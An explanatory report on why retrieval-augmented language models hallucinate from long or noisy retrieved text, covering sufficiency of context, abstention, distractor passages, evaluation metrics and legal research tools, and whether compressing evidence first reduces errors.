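# Hallucination from long or noisy retrieved text, and whether summarising the evidence first reduces it

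## How retrieval pipelines work and what counts as a hallucination in them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A search step finds relevant text, and a language model writes an answer from it. This lets a general-purpose model draw on documents outside its training data, such as a company's own files or recent court rulings. RAG is only a partial remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things their sources do not support, although vendors have sold it as a cure. Models still invent answers even when given the right documents, and many developers now shorten or summarise the retrieved text before the model answers. Whether this helps depends on where in the process the errors arise.

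### From question to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where a model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The probabilities add up to one even if the model has learned little about Canadian monetary policy. The system can therefore always pick a next token, so an answer without evidence can read as smoothly as one with it.

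A model can only use what fits in its context window, a maximum number of tokens that covers the instructions, the question, any supplied documents and the answer so far. A large document collection does not fit, so a component called the retriever chooses what to include. Software splits the collection into passages in advance, and the retriever scores each passage against the question. Older retrievers such as BM25 score by shared words. Newer ones use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, as Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a survey of RAG designs. The retriever then ranks the passages and gives the model the top k, perhaps five or ten. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, and a passage can score highly without answering it.

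The reader is the language model that writes the final answer. In the paper that gave the method its name, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the reader computes p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token yᵢ given the question x, a retrieved passage z and the tokens already written. The passage shifts the probabilities but doesn't fully determine them, because what the model learned in training still affects them. That early system conditioned on one passage at a time and pooled the results. In the pipeline that Mishra and colleagues treat as standard, the reader receives all k passages together, which made the length of the retrieved text a separate problem.

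A compressor is any step between the retriever and the reader that shortens or rewrites the retrieved text, whether by keeping selected sentences word for word or by having a model write a summary. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research software, includes an optional filtering and extraction step at this point in its diagram of a RAG system. Without a compressor, the reader works from the raw context, the passages as found. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search and whether to search again, so text accumulates over many steps. Mishra and colleagues list summarising and pruning among the ways to keep it manageable.

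### Correct, supported, withheld

An invented example shows how the pieces can go wrong. A user asks when the Harwick tram line opened to passengers, and the retriever returns three passages:

- Passage A: Construction of the Harwick line ended in 1998, and the line carried passengers from March 2001.
- Passage B: A neighbouring line opened in 1999.
- Passage C: The Harwick line opened to passengers in 2003. (This is a mistake in the source.)

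The correct answer is March 2001. A reader that confuses the end of construction with the opening will answer 1998 from Passage A, even though the correct date is in the same sentence. A reader that misses which line Passage B is about will answer 1999. A reader that relies on Passage C will answer 2003, which is the date that passage gives.

That last case is why "right or wrong" is too coarse a test. An answer can be correct, meaning true of the world. It can be supported, meaning that the supplied passages back it up. And where the passages do not settle the question, the reader ought to withhold an answer, which researchers call abstention. These three properties come apart:

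| Passages supplied | Reader's output | Correct? | Supported? | Was abstaining the right course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "March 2001" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A | "1998" | No | No | No |
| B | "March 2001" | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | "1999" | No | No | Yes |
| C | "2003" | No | Yes | No |
| B | "I cannot tell" | No answer | No claim | Yes |
| A | "I cannot tell" | No answer | No claim | No |

Hallucination here means an answer or claim that the retrieved sources do not support, even if it is true. Answering "March 2001" from Passage B alone is therefore a hallucination, even though the date is correct. Answering "2003" from Passage C is a different kind of error, because the passage supports that date but the date is wrong.

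Not all researchers define hallucination this way. Magesh and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it, so they would count "2003" as a hallucination. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) counts any answer that reads as a statement of fact and lacks the full reference phrase, which would include "2003" but not the lucky "March 2001". The table's verdict on abstaining from Passage C is also open to dispute. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts any answer given from misleading context as a failure, even one that matches the reference. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore rarely interchangeable.

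### How researchers score answers

The standard measures in question answering are exact match and token F1. Exact match (EM) lowercases the answer and a reference answer, strips punctuation and articles, and gives 1 if the two are then identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the answer. Against the reference "March 2001", the answer "in March 2001" gets 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1, since P is 2/3 and R is 1. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exact match suits only short, unambiguous answers. A list of accepted variants makes it less brittle.

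For studying hallucination, exact match has a worse defect, which is that it scores wrong answers and abstentions the same. "1999" and "I cannot tell from these passages" both score zero, although only the first misleads the user. A pipeline change that turned a hundred wrong, invented answers into abstentions would leave the exact-match score unchanged. F1 can even rank the invented answer higher. "March 1998" shares one of its two tokens with the reference, "March 2001", and scores 0.5, while the abstention still scores 0. Exact match also gives full marks to "March 2001" whether the reader found it in Passage A or guessed it.

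The abstention rate, the share of questions the reader declines to answer, fills part of this gap. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) counts a response as an abstention when it explicitly reports an inability to answer, insufficient evidence or a disagreement between sources that prevents a definite answer. But the rate alone doesn't show whether declining was right, and a system that declines every question never hallucinates. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* therefore also reports how often the model answers when it should abstain, and how often it abstains on questions it has already shown it can answer. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction-only safeguard reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but caused needless abstention on 10% of the answerable items.

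Support has to be measured separately. In entailment scoring, a program splits the answer into single claims. An entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one text supports another, then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, scored eight legal RAG systems this way. The system that combined BM25 with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer on questions about EU data protection law. Only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

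Automatic labels can also be unreliable. Das and colleagues report a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the rate for unsupported and contradicted claims together, but for the same system on a French-language civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers and the combined rate is 8.3%. The two rates presumably use different labels or reference texts, so comparisons are safe only between figures for the same rate. Entailment scoring also misses some failures by design. It accepts "2003", which comes from Passage C, and "construction ended in 1998", which is supported but does not answer the question.

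A second language model can also act as judge. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to find the fraction of answers that contain any claim the evidence does not support. This can catch "March 2001, after a dispute over signalling", where the date is right but the dispute is made up. The main weakness is that the judge may be wrong. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (2025) reports 96% agreement on the hallucination label over 50 samples, but it compared two runs of the same prompt at slightly different randomness settings, which shows consistency but not whether a careful person would have reached the same verdicts.

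Mistakes in a reference answer also distort any measure that relies on it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment law, using a compilation by government attorneys as the answer key. An academic tool called STARA scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found that many were omissions by the attorneys, and the score rose to 92%.

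### A test of legal research tools

Legal research is a demanding test for RAG because lawyers need both a true statement of the law and an authority that supports it. By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, were selling RAG tools to American lawyers, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 legal questions and publicly registered them in advance. Between March and May 2024, they tested three commercial tools on these questions and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the first label on 85.4% of them.

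Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers, meaning correct and properly sourced, to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, according to the study's chart. So retrieval reduced hallucinations, but both legal tools still made many errors.

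A hallucination rate can be misleading when many responses are incomplete. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on a little over one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, which in this study means a refusal or an answer without citations. Excluding incomplete responses, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

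Each of the tram errors has a counterpart here. Westlaw's tool retrieved the right text but misread it, as with Passage A. It said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant. When asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by someone else, a near match like Passage B. In a trial run before the registered test, it also answered a question on abortion law using a real case that, like Passage C, was out of date, because the Supreme Court had since overturned the standard it described.

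A compressor might make a passage harder to misread, but it cannot restore one that the retriever missed, so how much it could help depends on what causes the hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues judged that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. A single hallucination can have several causes. These shares are informed estimates, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not exactly which text reached the model.

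The study is now out of date as a guide to particular products, and its rates were never estimates for everyday use because its questions were deliberately hard. Later results vary. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found 78–81% accuracy for four other products, under rules that let vendors withdraw before publication. Das and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 8% to 48% of answers, using models that newer ones have since overtaken. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel.

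### The argument for summarising first

If readers go wrong with the right passage in front of them, it is natural to suspect that they have too much else in front of them as well. Spelled out, the case for a compressor runs as follows:

1. Length and noise in the retrieved text cause a material share of readers' errors.
2. A reader makes fewer errors from a shorter text that contains the same evidence.
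3. The compressor keeps the evidence.
4. The compressor adds nothing false.
5. So summarising the evidence first reduces hallucination.

No compressor will satisfy the third and fourth premises every time, but the conclusion can still hold if the summary corrects more answers than it damages. The damage is easy to miss, however. Suppose a compressor shortens Passage A to "The Harwick line opened in 1998". A reader that then answers 1998 is faithful to everything it received, and an entailment model that compares the answer with the summary will pass it. Finding the error requires a comparison with the original passage.

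## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

The case for summarising depends on the retrieved text containing the evidence, and sometimes it doesn't. If the search on the Harwick tram line returns only Passage B, which is about a neighbouring line, any date the reader gives is a fabrication, and shortening the passage would not help.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. The text is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

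Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. Passage B is relevant because it gives the opening date of a nearby line, but it does not give enough information to date the Harwick line. Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which means that the text supports a particular answer. A system can judge sufficiency without knowing the answer in advance, so it can run the check while a user waits. Passage C is sufficient because it gives a date, but the date is wrong, so the passage does not entail the correct answer.

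Sufficiency is harder to judge when answering a question requires combining several facts. A text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. If it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the reader can work out the answer without guessing.

Context can be sufficient even when the question or part of the text is ambiguous, provided the text resolves the ambiguity. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", a text that describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball is sufficient, because it distinguishes the two and answers for each. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it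 sufficient. Joren and colleagues also count contradictory text as insufficient, so Passages A and C are each sufficient alone but insufficient together.

Labelling by hand is slow, so the researchers built an automatic rater. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to list the smaller questions behind each question, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then answer each one and label the text as sufficient or insufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, the rater matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, though with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. An entailment model that was given the reference answers scored 83%, mainly because it labelled some sufficient texts as insufficient.

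The rater judged the text sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages. In Musique and HotPotQA, where many questions require several facts, the share was about 45%. Raising the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

### Retrieval and abstention in 2024

Retrieval made more answers correct but made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

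A fall in abstention is not bad in itself, because a model should abstain less once it has the answer in front of it. A chart caption in the paper links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, where most questions have sufficient text. The problem is clearer when the results are split by sufficiency, as in these figures for the hand-labelled questions:

| Model | Retrieved text | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
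| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models gave some wrong answers even when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, so better retrieval alone would not eliminate errors. When the text was insufficient, Gemini answered two in five questions incorrectly.

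On the larger benchmarks, leading models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that lacked sufficient text. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text supplies one of the facts needed and the model fills in the rest from its training. The rater's mistakes also account for some of these correct answers. Where the text really is insufficient, such answers are correct hallucinations, like "March 2001" from Passage B.

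### Newer models

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced a flaw, such as leaving out a chief executive's name or giving two different revenue figures. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, refusing correctly in 73.0% of the flawed cases. With several documents, its rate was 36.1%, and the highest rate, from DeepSeek-R1, was only 47.4%.

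These figures understate how well models notice missing evidence. A refusal counted only if the model also picked the right reason out of six, and missing information was the easiest reason to identify. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many later models gave plausible but unsupported answers when evidence was insufficient, while Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large Chinese model, abstained on 12% of the questions it could have answered.

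The newest test reverses the 2024 finding about retrieval. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, with a retriever that searched a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. That copy contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about later additions, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. The copy lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the retriever finds passages that look relevant but lack the answer.

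On average, models correctly abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions with retrieval, up from 17.1% without it. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of 40 configurations, each of which was a model with step-by-step reasoning either on or off. Models also attempted more of the answerable questions with retrieval (97.3%) than without it (90.6%).

The conflict with the 2024 result arises partly because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions. But abstention in the Minecraft test also rose by that measure, from about 12% to 19%. The models' starting points probably matter more. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate was 100% and could only fall, whereas most of the newer models rarely abstained.

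Correct abstention rates also varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B abstained correctly on only 13.0%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. The proprietary models tested were all smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

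The results also depend on what counts as abstaining. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that Minecraft has no such item, so it would give 0 armour points. The correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, since an item's absence from an old wiki does not prove that it doesn't exist. Under the looser grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), pointing out a problem with the question counts as abstaining. With retrieval, premise denials made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable Minecraft questions. Counting them as abstentions does not change the finding that retrieval helps.

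Letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that developers reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

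Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A reader that is 60% sure of "1999" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering, so it should abstain. Human feedback can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models learn to match that preference.

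The evidence for this account is a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, and neither tests retrieval directly. Training can change how often a model abstains. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers trained to abstain when documents lack the answer, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The effect is also hard to control. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer, and its abstention rate on Musique questions fell from 11.8% to about 2%. Incentives alone also cannot explain why the same model abstains more or less often depending on the text it receives.

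Readers may also treat a passage on a similar topic as support for an answer. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this "false positive retrieval" in its classification of errors by assistants that store notes on past conversations. The Minecraft test offers some evidence for it. Each question began with a short scene from the game, which often led the retriever to passages about the scene instead of the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, correct abstention rose for all ten models they tested, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B at first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from it.

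Such answers are hard to catch afterwards. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four methods that use the model's answer to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. It used invented news stories so that models could not answer from memory. The methods scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at ranking sufficient text above insufficient text, where 0.5 is chance.

Models can favour familiar answers even without retrieval. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists after giving a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and in many cases the model failed to apply relevant facts that it could state when asked about them separately. This is only indirect evidence about RAG.

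In other cases the text contains part of the answer and the model fills in the rest, which Ha and colleagues call "context overextension". For example, a model might read that construction of a tram line ended in 1998 and conclude that the line opened that year. Such guesses are sometimes right, which makes the behaviour harder to train away. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on the unanswerable Minecraft questions, although its training data predate the new items. Thakur and colleagues think it guessed correctly from the game's older rules.

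Ha and colleagues traced each wrong answer to an unanswerable question back to the earliest failure. In 97.7% of cases, that failure came before retrieval, when the system wrote unsupported or overgeneralised notes into its memory.

### Answering selectively

If readers cannot be relied on to abstain, a separate step can decide for them. The simplest rule is to withhold every answer when the rater labels the text insufficient, but this would also discard the many answers that are right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine two signals:

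1. A model called FLAMe labels the text as sufficient or insufficient. It splits the text into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole if any one piece is sufficient, so it can miss answers that depend on facts in different pieces.
2. The reader rates its own confidence. Commercial models give their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and repeatedly asks the model whether its answer is correct.
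3. A logistic regression turns both signals into an estimated risk of error, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = a + bs + cr. Here s is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, r is the reader's confidence, and the weights a, b and c come from questions with known answers.
4. The operator sets a threshold, and the system withholds any answer whose risk is above it.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and normally raises accuracy among the answers given. Suppose a reader gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the system withholds the 40 riskiest answers and 30 of them are wrong, 50 of the remaining 60 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, but users lose ten correct answers. That loss might be more acceptable in a medical service than in a brainstorming tool.

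Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by more than five points over confidence alone for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA when the model answered about 70% of the questions. The label made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on Musique. The method is also designed to select correct answers rather than supported ones, so it will let through a confident "March 2001" based on Passage B, which may be acceptable in a quiz but not in legal research.

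### What a compressor can do about missing evidence

A compressor cannot supply missing evidence, so the most useful thing it can do with Passage B is report that the passage gives no date for the Harwick line. Some systems that rewrite passages as notes do this. A compressor that always writes a summary might instead produce "The tram line opened in 1999" and omit that this was a different line. A sufficiency check would pass this summary, so it has to use the raw context, as an entailment check does.

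It is also risky for an extractive compressor to return an empty text when it finds no useful sentence, because this leaves the reader model roughly where it would be without retrieval. In the Minecraft test, models without retrieval correctly abstained on only 17.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 56.4% when they had five passages that did not contain the answer. An empty result may not have exactly the same effect as no retrieval, but it is safer for the compressor to state that it found no answer than to return nothing.

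Even an explicit report that the evidence is missing may not stop the reader from answering. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models can detect that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. A pipeline can avoid this by abstaining whenever the compressor reports no evidence, without calling the reader. However, it would then lose any correct answers the reader could have given from its training, and if the compressor wrongly reports no evidence, it would also withhold an answer that the passages support.

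## Irrelevant passages that look relevant

Passage B can mislead a reader on its own or when Passage A, which has the right date, is next to it. Researchers call Passage B a distractor, meaning a passage that does not contain the answer but can lead the reader to give one. The effect of distractors on readers is some of the best evidence that noise in the retrieved text causes errors, which is the first premise of the case for summarising.

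### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this idea into a number. They give a model a question q and a single irrelevant passage p, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a reader model gets the question about the Harwick line together with Passage B, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to abstaining, 0.6 to "1999" and 0.1 to other answers. The distracting effect of Passage B is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For a passage about chess titles, the same model might abstain with probability 0.98, which gives a distracting effect of 0.02. The test takes little compute because the model only has to assign a probability to abstaining, without generating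 an answer.

The score can also rise because a reader answers from memory. If it has memorised that the line opened in March 2001, it may give that date whatever the passage contains, even though the passage did not mislead it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore compare scores only between passages for the same question, since memory should affect those scores about equally.

In tests of seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, largely the same passages were the most distracting for each model, but the size of the effect could differ greatly. One passage had a distraction score of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

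### Types of distractor

Search results do not include every kind of distractor, so Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. They asked for four types, shown here with invented tram examples:

- Related topic: the passage covers a nearby subject but does not answer the question. "The Harwick depot employs 140 people."
- Hypothetical: the passage describes an imagined situation in which the answer would be different. "Under the original plan, the Harwick line would have opened in 1996."
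- Negation: the passage gives a wrong answer and denies it. "It is a common misconception that the Harwick line opened in 1999."
- Modal statement: the passage gives a wrong answer but marks it as uncertain. "The Harwick line may have opened in 1999."

Modal statements were the most distracting of the four on average. Related-topic passages were the least distracting, probably because they need not contain anything that could pass for an answer. In one test, Falcon-3-3B had to name the film that features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage, which contained the correct answer, named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model gave that film as its answer.

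The evidence on negation is mixed. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that contained the answer and found that a negated passage often raised accuracy. A passage that denies a wrong answer might help a reader rule out that answer, if the reader notices the denial.

### Distractors beside the right answer

A reader that has the gold passage could in principle ignore everything else. To find out whether readers do, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold passage with one distractor, using questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They called a distractor weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8, and they averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. For five of the seven models, the table gives the accuracy with the gold passage alone and the percentage points that each model lost once it also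 had a distractor:

| Reader | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding a single hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Length is unlikely to explain the drop, because two short passages are far from a long context, and a weak distractor of about the same length did much less harm.

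The largest model lost the least, but it still lost 6 points. But the scores depend on the model, so a hard distractor for the 70-billion-parameter model is one that misleads that model. The table shows how much damage a hard distractor does when one is present, but not how often one appears.

### Why better search can make it worse

Retrievers rank irrelevant passages highly when those passages look relevant. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher an irrelevant passage ranked, the more it distracted the model answering the question. When they added a reranker, a second model that rereads the top results and reorders them, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting. The reranker does move relevant passages up, but the irrelevant ones it also ranks highly are the most convincing.

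*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria. The embedding-based retriever e5 returned wrong passages that were all about Nigeria, including one that gives the months when the wind reaches different parts of the country. The word-matching retriever BM25 returned passages about the Gulf Stream and the British climate, which a reader can dismiss more easily.

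They also tested this by combining one passage containing the answer with varying numbers of wrong passages from different retrievers. Wrong passages from e5 did more harm than the same number from BM25, which did more harm than random passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with related ones. This result casts doubt on the "needle in a haystack" tests that developers use to show that a model can handle long inputs, because those tests often hide the answer among unrelated text.

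In an ordinary pipeline, accuracy rises and then falls as more passages are added. Each extra passage might contain the answer, but it might also be a distractor, and lower-ranked passages are less likely to add anything new. On Natural Questions, the top 40 passages from e5 contained the answer for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25. Yet as Jin and colleagues added passages from e5, the accuracy of all four models they tested first rose and then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly.

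A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that they had trained on 200,000 examples of answering from retrieved text scored as follows on the same questions:

| Passages supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62.8% |
| 20 | 62.9% |
| 30 | 61.5% |
| 40 | 59.8% |

The rise from 10 to 20 passages is negligible, but the later fall of 3 points is clear, even in a model trained to cope with noise. This is a reason to give the model fewer of a strong retriever's results, or to filter them first, but not to prefer a weak retriever, which misses more answers.

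### How few distractors it takes

Filtering may have to be very thorough. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled a 128,000-token context with one gold passage and a changing mix of harmless filler and distractors (related passages that lacked the answer). For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm. The pattern was similar for most of the models and question sets, including the larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

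Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it writes the next one. The weights add up to one, so passages compete for them. Each token gets a raw score, and its weight is proportional to e raised to the power of that score, so small differences in score become large differences in weight. If a is the total pull of the distractor text when all of it is filler, b is its pull when all of it is related passages, and p is the share that is related, the weight on the gold passage is roughly

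1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

Gao and colleagues measured scores in the small group of attention components in Llama-3.1-8B that look up information in the context. Related passages scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, which makes b about e^5.83 ≈ 340 times as large as a. When 10% of the distractor text is related, the related text contributes 0.1 × 340 = 34 units of pull and the filler contributes 0.9. The related passages then account for 97% of the distractors' total pull, and adding more changes little.

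The formula applies only to attention, and accuracy falls less abruptly. A remedy based on the formula, changing the calculation to give the highest scores more of the weight, made accuracy worse, probably because the model had never been trained that way.

To test filtering, the researchers started with 131,000 tokens and removed either related passages or random ones in steps. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way, so almost all of the benefit came from shortening the text. Removing related passages helped more than removing random ones only when almost no related passages were left. A compressor that drops most distractors but keeps a few may therefore improve accuracy little more than random shortening would.

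A smaller experiment fits this pattern. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) gave Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, one gold passage and 19 related passages without the answer. Exact match fell to 24.5%, from 52.5% with the gold passage alone. Replacing 15 of the 19 related passages with passages from far down the ranking raised it only to 30.5%. The number of passages was the same, so the 6-point gain came from having fewer related passages. The remaining 22-point drop could come from the four related passages still included or from the length of the text.

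### Earlier studies, and the puzzle of random passages

Research on irrelevant text in prompts predates most of this work on retrieval. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy school arithmetic problems. A problem about fairground tickets, for example, might also mention how far a neighbour travels to the bus station. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, working step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every variation tried for only 6% of the problems.

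Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the same topic as the problem (63.1% accuracy) than when they were unrelated to it (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. These models are long out of date, but *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found significant sensitivity to irrelevant context with a more tightly controlled set of problems.

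*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) found that passages from even a strong retriever lowered a model's performance on two sets of reasoning questions, StrategyQA and Fermi, and that random passages lowered it sharply.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of related and random passages. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a related passage might be about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Given only the passage containing the answer, Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly. Adding one related passage reduced this to 42.8%, but adding 14 random passages raised it slightly, to 58.6%. In a more realistic test, adding random passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, and even strings of random words helped.

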